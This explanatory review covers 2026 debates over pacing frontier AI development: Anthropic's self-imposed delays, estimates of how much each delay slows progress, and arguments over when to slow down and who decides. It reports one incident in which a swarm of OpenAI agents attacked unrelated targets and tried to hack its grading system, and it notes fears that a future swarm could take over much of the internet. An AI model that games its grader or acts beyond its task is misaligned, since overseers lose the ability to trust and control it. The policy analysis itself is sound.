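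That limit is very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event would be far worse than a plane crash.

In principle, this rule adds time where the danger is greatest, late in the takeoff period. It also rewards a company for making its models safer, not only for slowing down. A company could, for example, choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model caught misbehaving. But the risk estimates depend on judgement, and companies would press assessors to lower them. A rule based on near-term risk might also fail to account for long-term safety research and the danger that rivals copy or steal what a company develops.

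By late November, writers at the AI Futures Project had come to oppose a similar rule. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes that let a company deploy a model once it has convinced auditors that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgements while under pressure to approve. Westover compares waiting for a model to fail such a review to braking only at the edge of a cliff. The August rule is somewhat broader, since its assessors would consider all of a company's work, not just its deployments. But it needs the same science of risk assessment, which does not yet exist.

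### Requests and commitments

"Pacing" is now a popular idea, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Supporters and opponents can therefore argue about different policies.

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development, not to start using them. IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to pace is a good response. IFP thinks the first has some empirical support and the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The employees do not defend any of the three in detail in the letter.

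Anthropic's public position became more definite over the year. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two require other companies or governments to take part.

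In November, Amodei set out principles for American legislation and announced several measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for it. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the principles and the measures, and the table compares some of them.

| Subject | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done itself |
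|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Started working with embedded evaluators |
| New models in AI research | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen | Adopted a 14-day wait for research on capabilities |
| Training | Official power to block runs that are too dangerous | Delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |
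| Releases | Official power to block releases that are too dangerous | Paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |

Amodei also wants the law to set capability thresholds at which training or deployment would have to stop if safety and security had not kept up. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. But Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

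The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calculates that if six generations of models separate today's AI from one that humans cannot stop, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

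Even 84 days may be too high, because Häggström assumes no progress happens during each wait, but researchers can keep working with older models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would delay AI development. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a 15 percent cap on capability compute.

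| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 | About a year until AI development accelerates explosively |

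These are rough estimates from a group that favours a much longer slowdown, and Lifland's are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Even so, the six-week delay probably slows progress less than the 14-day wait, despite being three times as long, because it happens only once and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay.

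### Pauses that have happened

OpenAI paused training after a security incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

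Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining to secure its model against theft and improve its alignment, not in response to an incident or a credible fear of one. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial risk, but Lifland estimates that the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

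The two cases show that a laboratory can interrupt training without a law or an agreement with its rivals. They do not show whether a company would stop for many months while its rivals continued, as the stricter proposals would require.

### A rule that waits for a threshold

IFP's conditional form of pacing would need a threshold for each kind of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that work to serving customers, developing applications, or making further automation safer. Other research could continue, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

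IFP wants any early measures to meet five conditions. They should address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. They should also not disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused. IFP therefore recommends preparation rather than limits for now, including a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing, and at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models.

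A conditional rule avoids an unnecessary slowdown if the danger never appears. But it works only if officials notice in time that the threshold has been met and have already decided what to do. Anthropic's experience with its own threshold is discouraging. The company declared the threshold met eight days after warning investors that it might soon meet it, and was then still considering what that implied. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have if progress remained exponential, and does not have an answer.

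### Doubts about who decides

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the competition. He thinks Amodei's warnings are a reason to give him less power. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The later delay is some evidence against that view because it carries a real commercial risk, but Anthropic, whose sincerity is in question, made that decision itself and chose the timing.

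Giving the decision to a government creates different dangers. Under a rule based on risk estimates, officials could favour one company or punish another, and bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. A limit on compute shares leaves less room for favouritism because it applies to every frontier company equally. A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations, but the violations would be easier to expose. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for any decision to block a model. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, but prefers them to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

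Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but adds that liability alone does not give companies strong enough incentives.

### The benefits a slowdown might lose

IFP warns that AI should not be slowed lightly, because faster progress could bring economic growth and new cures. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would postpone those benefits almost indefinitely. wolajacy argues that rapid investment drives most current progress, and that if a pause interrupted it, investors would be slow to return, leaving progress to depend on gradual improvements in chips.

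This objection conflicts with the fear of overhang, which assumes that investment continues and compute accumulates during a pause. An opponent of pausing can reasonably worry about either a collapse in investment or an overhang, but the two cannot both happen in full.

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it very unlikely that people would permanently abandon a technology as valuable as AI. She also argues that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. This argument is persuasive if AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction. For someone who thinks the risk is very small, the deaths and lost income during a long delay could matter more.

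### Whether to start now or at automated coding

In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time AI fully automates coding. It defines this as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would clearly be good, while others expected it to be neutral or slightly good. All supported a moderate trial, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research.

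The main argument for waiting to slow down is that an early slowdown mostly delays automated coding and adds less time to the more dangerous period afterwards. Slowing down early may also use up part of the US lead over China, unless American companies use the time to make theft harder.

Waiting until AI automates coding before slowing down also assumes that a government will recognise the moment and act on it. Officials might change their minds, or might not agree that AI had automated coding until it had passed a more dangerous milestone. Starting early would give them practice and set a precedent. Westover adds that a company that slows down now shows its rivals it is serious, while a promise to stop later is hard to believe.

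By December 1, Lifland was arguing for a pause on AI research as soon as possible. The United States would use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei rejects a pause but also wants to slow down now. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning of the takeoff period does nearly as well as one at the best later date, which gives some support to starting early.

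The disagreement is partly about when AI will automate research. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that immediate pacing would make sense if automated coding were very near, and its forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, there is little time to act before the milestone, especially if a rule takes months to prepare. Someone who expects automated research in the early 2030s can more reasonably begin with trials and better ways to check compliance.
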